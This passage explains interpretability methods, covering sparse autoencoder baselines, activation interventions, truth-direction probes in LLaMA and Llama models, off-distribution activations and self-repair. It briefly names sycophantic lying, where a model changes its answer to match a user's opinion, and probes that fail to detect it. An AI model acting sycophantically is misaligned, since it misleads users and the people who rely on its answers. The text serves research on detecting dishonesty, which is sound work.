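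The baselines are less random than they sound. The figures for explained variance and editing come from the soft-frozen version, where a vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in a direction learned in training. By comparison, a random vector in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a component of about 0.02 along any given direction. With a fully fixed decoder, explained variance fell to 0.58 in one type of autoencoder. In another, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 after full training.

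Even so, 0.6 is a high editing score for random dictionary vectors. The editing test trains a mask that selects which features to swap, and training can find a useful combination among more than 70,000 vectors. Successful editing is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the individual vectors.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known vectors. Three of the four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the vectors, while the fourth recovered 43%. They present their findings as a criticism of the usual scores, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

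### Features of the data and features of the model

Some interpretability researchers argue more broadly against studying one layer's activations in isolation. They want to find features of the model, which are patterns that its later computation uses, but they say this approach tends to find features of the data, which are patterns that help to describe the activations.

Suppose a network adds two numbers, x and y, and a researcher tests it only on inputs where y = x². The activations will lie on a curve, and tests in the original activation space will confirm it. But the network would add any other pair of numbers in the same way, so it doesn't use the curve to calculate the sum.

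Clusters raise the same problem. If activations form four clumps, for red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, a clustering algorithm will correctly find four groups. But later layers might read colour and shape as two separate quantities or treat the four combinations as unrelated categories, and the clumps would be in the same positions either way.

A layer's activations can also vary in directions that later layers don't use. For example, a network might compute x² as a suitably weighted sum of ten neurons' outputs. The next layer uses only that sum, but the ten outputs also vary in other directions, and PCA can't show which direction matters.

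Defenders of activation-based methods reply that activations are a sensible place to start, because later layers take them as input. An intervention can then show which patterns the model uses. A pattern can also be useful to people even if the model uses different categories. For example, someone can detect red squares whether or not the model has a separate category for them.

Another answer is to use information about later layers when looking for features. Researchers can compute how sensitive the output is to each direction, or train a dictionary to predict the next layer's output. Critics agree that this helps, but they think it concedes their point that activations alone are not enough. It also doesn't solve every case, because if several layers pass the curve y = x² along without using it, a method that compares those layers will still find it.

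The criticism is strongest against claims about how a model computes its answers. It matters less for a monitor that only has to detect something, as long as the pattern also holds in the data the monitor will run on.

### How to run an intervention

An intervention tests whether later computation responds to a direction. The basic procedure has five steps:

1. The researcher fixes a layer, a token position and a direction v of length 1, computed from examples that the test will not use.
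2. The researcher chooses a change. A shift replaces the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the size. A removal replaces it with h − ((h − μ) · v)v, where μ is the average activation, so that every input ends up at the average position along v.
3. Before running the model, the researcher writes down which outputs should change, in which direction, and which should stay the same.
4. The model runs with the changed activation, and the later layers compute as usual.
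5. The researcher repeats the test with many random directions, using changes of the same length.

The random directions show how much an arbitrary shift of that size at the layer changes the output. But a direction can easily have a larger effect than these. For small shifts, the change in an output is proportional to the cosine between v and the direction to which that output is most sensitive. In 4,096 dimensions, this cosine is typically about 1/64 for a random direction, so a direction with a cosine of only 0.1 would have more than six times the typical random effect.

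A stricter control is to shuffle the labels, compute the difference between the two group means and scale it to the same length as the vector being tested. Such differences lie mostly along directions in which activations vary, and later layers are more likely to respond to those directions. The direction for an unrelated concept is another useful control.

Shifting activations along a direction also supports a different conclusion from removing that direction. If the shift changes the output as predicted, later layers can respond to the direction. The model was relying on something along that direction for those inputs if removing it damages the output.

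### From plot to intervention in *The Geometry of Truth*

Marks and Tegmark's 2023 study covers only LLaMA-2 models, which are now old, but it is still a good example of the whole sequence. The PCA plots described earlier suggested that a boundary separates true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark then trained probes and tested them on other datasets. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons, such as "x is larger than y", correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish translations.

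The probes might have been detecting probable text instead of truth. In the statements about translations, truth correlated at 0.95 with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigned to the text. In the negated versions, the correlation was −0.89. Marks and Tegmark therefore trained another probe on text that made no factual claims and ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. This probe did well where truth and probability were positively correlated, but worse than chance on some datasets where they were negatively correlated. The truth probes were therefore using something besides probability.

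For the intervention, they gave the model two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new statement about a Spanish word for it to label. They added the truth direction to the activations at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it at the end of a true one. They measured D, the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", and reported

effect = (D for shifted false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

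An effect of 0 means the shift did nothing, and 1 means the model treated the shifted false statements like true ones. If D were −0.5 for false statements, +0.5 for true ones and +0.27 for shifted false ones, the effect would be 0.77. The table gives the effect for false statements first, then the matching effect for true statements.

| Data used to find the direction | 13B, difference in means | 13B, logistic regression | 70B, difference in means | 70B, logistic regression |
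|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.58 / 0.89 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.95 | 0.61 / 1.00 |
| Larger than and smaller than | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.66 / 1.03 | 0.54 / 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.68 / 0.27 | 0.18 / 0.46 |

A direction learned from statements about cities changed how the models judged Spanish translations, which a quirk of the city statements would not explain. Marks and Tegmark also conclude that directions found by difference in means influence the output more than those found by logistic regression, even though the two kinds of probe classify the translations about equally well.

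The comparison between the two kinds of probe isn't quite fair, because the shifts had different lengths. Marks and Tegmark made each shift just long enough to move the average false statement to the average true one, as measured by that probe's score. For the difference in means, the shift is the full arrow between the averages. For logistic regression, it is only the arrow's projection onto the probe's weights. If the cosine between the arrow and the weights were 0.3, the shift would be 30% as long. Repeating the test with equal lengths would show how much of the gap remains.

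The direction in the last row of the table, which comes from likely and unlikely text, worked nearly as well in some conditions as the truth directions, although it is a poor guide to truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the strong correlation between truth and probability in the translations may explain this. Testing the same directions on negated translations would help to separate the effects of truth and probability. Marks and Tegmark did not compare their directions with random ones of equal length. The experiment is therefore good evidence that later layers respond to these directions, but weaker evidence that they respond to truth in particular.

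### What later work found about truth directions

Researchers still disagree about how general these directions are. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compares probes trained on seven datasets to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The probes' directions were mostly nearly perpendicular to each other. How well a probe worked on another task depended on how similar the tasks were, and training on a mixture of tasks didn't overcome this limit. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes transfer well, including to logical variations of a statement and to question answering.

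The choice of layer explains some failures. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on simple facts was nearly perfect on similar facts from layer 4 onwards. On negated facts, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning it ranked almost every false statement above every true one. In the middle layers, it worked on both simple and negated facts.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that general and specific truth directions coexist. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They barely beat chance (AUROC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lying, where the model changes its answer to match the user's opinion. They also failed when the prompt asked for dishonest statements, so that a true statement counted as a lie. But a single probe trained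 on all the datasets did well on all of them, so poor transfer between two datasets doesn't rule out a shared direction.

Ying and colleagues also found that the ordinary cosine similarity between two probes' directions predicted transfer only moderately well (R² = 0.56), while a version weighted by the covariance of the test data predicted it almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). This is a reason to be cautious about claims that treat truth directions as unrelated because their ordinary cosines are near 0. The near-perfect fit is less surprising than it looks, because the weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The probe trained on that kind of data is nearly always right, so agreeing with it is almost the same as being accurate.

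The intervention results differed from the probe results. Ying and colleagues shifted activations in Llama-3.1-8B while it answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a plausible wrong one. Shifts along directions specific to one kind of truth raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which means the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's rose by about 5%. Shifts along the general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, which reduced the ratio by about 7%.

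They suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, which a probe can read but later layers don't use as a unit. It may also include variation related to sycophancy, which has little to do with factual questions. The direction for sycophancy alone did even more harm. These effects are small, and the main results don't include random directions of the same length for comparison, so the difference between general and specific directions needs further testing. Even so, the result shows that a direction that classifies well on many datasets may be a poor choice for changing the model's answers.

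### Activations that the model never produces

An intervention can create an activation that no real input would produce, so the model's response may reveal little about how it processes real inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds this problem across a wide range of methods and notes that some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

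Moving activations outside their natural range isn't always harmful. Suppose two coordinates are always equal, and an intervention changes (1, 1) to (−1, 1). If later layers read only the first coordinate, the result is still informative. But if some neuron fires only when the two coordinates differ, the intervention switches on a computation that never happens normally.

Changing an activation can even produce the predicted output through a pathway that is normally inactive. Suppose that an activation's first coordinate is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but no later layer uses it. The second coordinate is always 0 on real inputs, and the model would answer "TRUE" if it were positive. The direction (1, 1)/√2 separates the labels perfectly. If a researcher shifts the false activation (−1, 0) along this direction until its projection matches that of a true one, it becomes (0,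 1), and the model answers "TRUE". The experiment appears to succeed, although the model never uses this direction on real inputs. Shifting along the difference in means would have changed only the first coordinate and had no effect on the answer.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews a dispute over how often such dormant pathways matter in practice. Its experiments add pathways that have no effect on ordinary test prompts, so researchers know which interventions are misleading and can score methods for detecting them.

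One common check compares changed activations with natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that changed activations in Gemma 3 had cosines above 0.99 with the originals and were between 0.91 and 1.10 times their length, and treats this as evidence that they stayed in the natural range. The lengths support that, but the cosines are weaker evidence. The middle 90% of natural pairs had cosines of 0.997 or more, so a changed activation at 0.991 would lie outside that range. When nearly all activations point the same way, it is better to centre them and then measure how far each changed activation lies from its nearest natural neighbours.

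Smaller changes to the activations help, and so does moving them along a path through natural activations. Wurgaft and colleagues used such a path, a curve through the days of the week.

### Backup pathways

An intervention can also miss a structure that the model does use, because other parts of the model compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one component in language models recalling facts, later components partly compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same behaviour for individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, in models of several sizes and families. The compensation was incomplete, leaving a small but noticeable change in the output.

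Suppose a component adds 2.0 to the correct answer's logit. When a researcher removes it, later components add 1.6 more, so the logit falls by only 0.4. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the component hardly matters. To measure its direct contribution, the researcher can hold the later components at their original values during the removal. The logit then falls by 2.0.

Removing one direction can also leave the same information in other directions at that layer. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all their truth datasets, removed its direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this several times, and the first five directions all classified statements well. Removing any one of them might leave the model's answers unchanged even if the model relies on the same information.

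An appendix to Marks and Tegmark's paper explains why to remove the difference in means rather than the direction given by a probe's weights. If two groups have the same average activation, no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess. Removing the difference in means makes the averages equal, but removing the probe's direction usually doesn't. The researcher should then train a new probe on held-out examples to check that the label can no longer be predicted. If a nonlinear probe can still predict it, later layers may be able to recover it too, so unchanged answers would not show that the model doesn't use the information.
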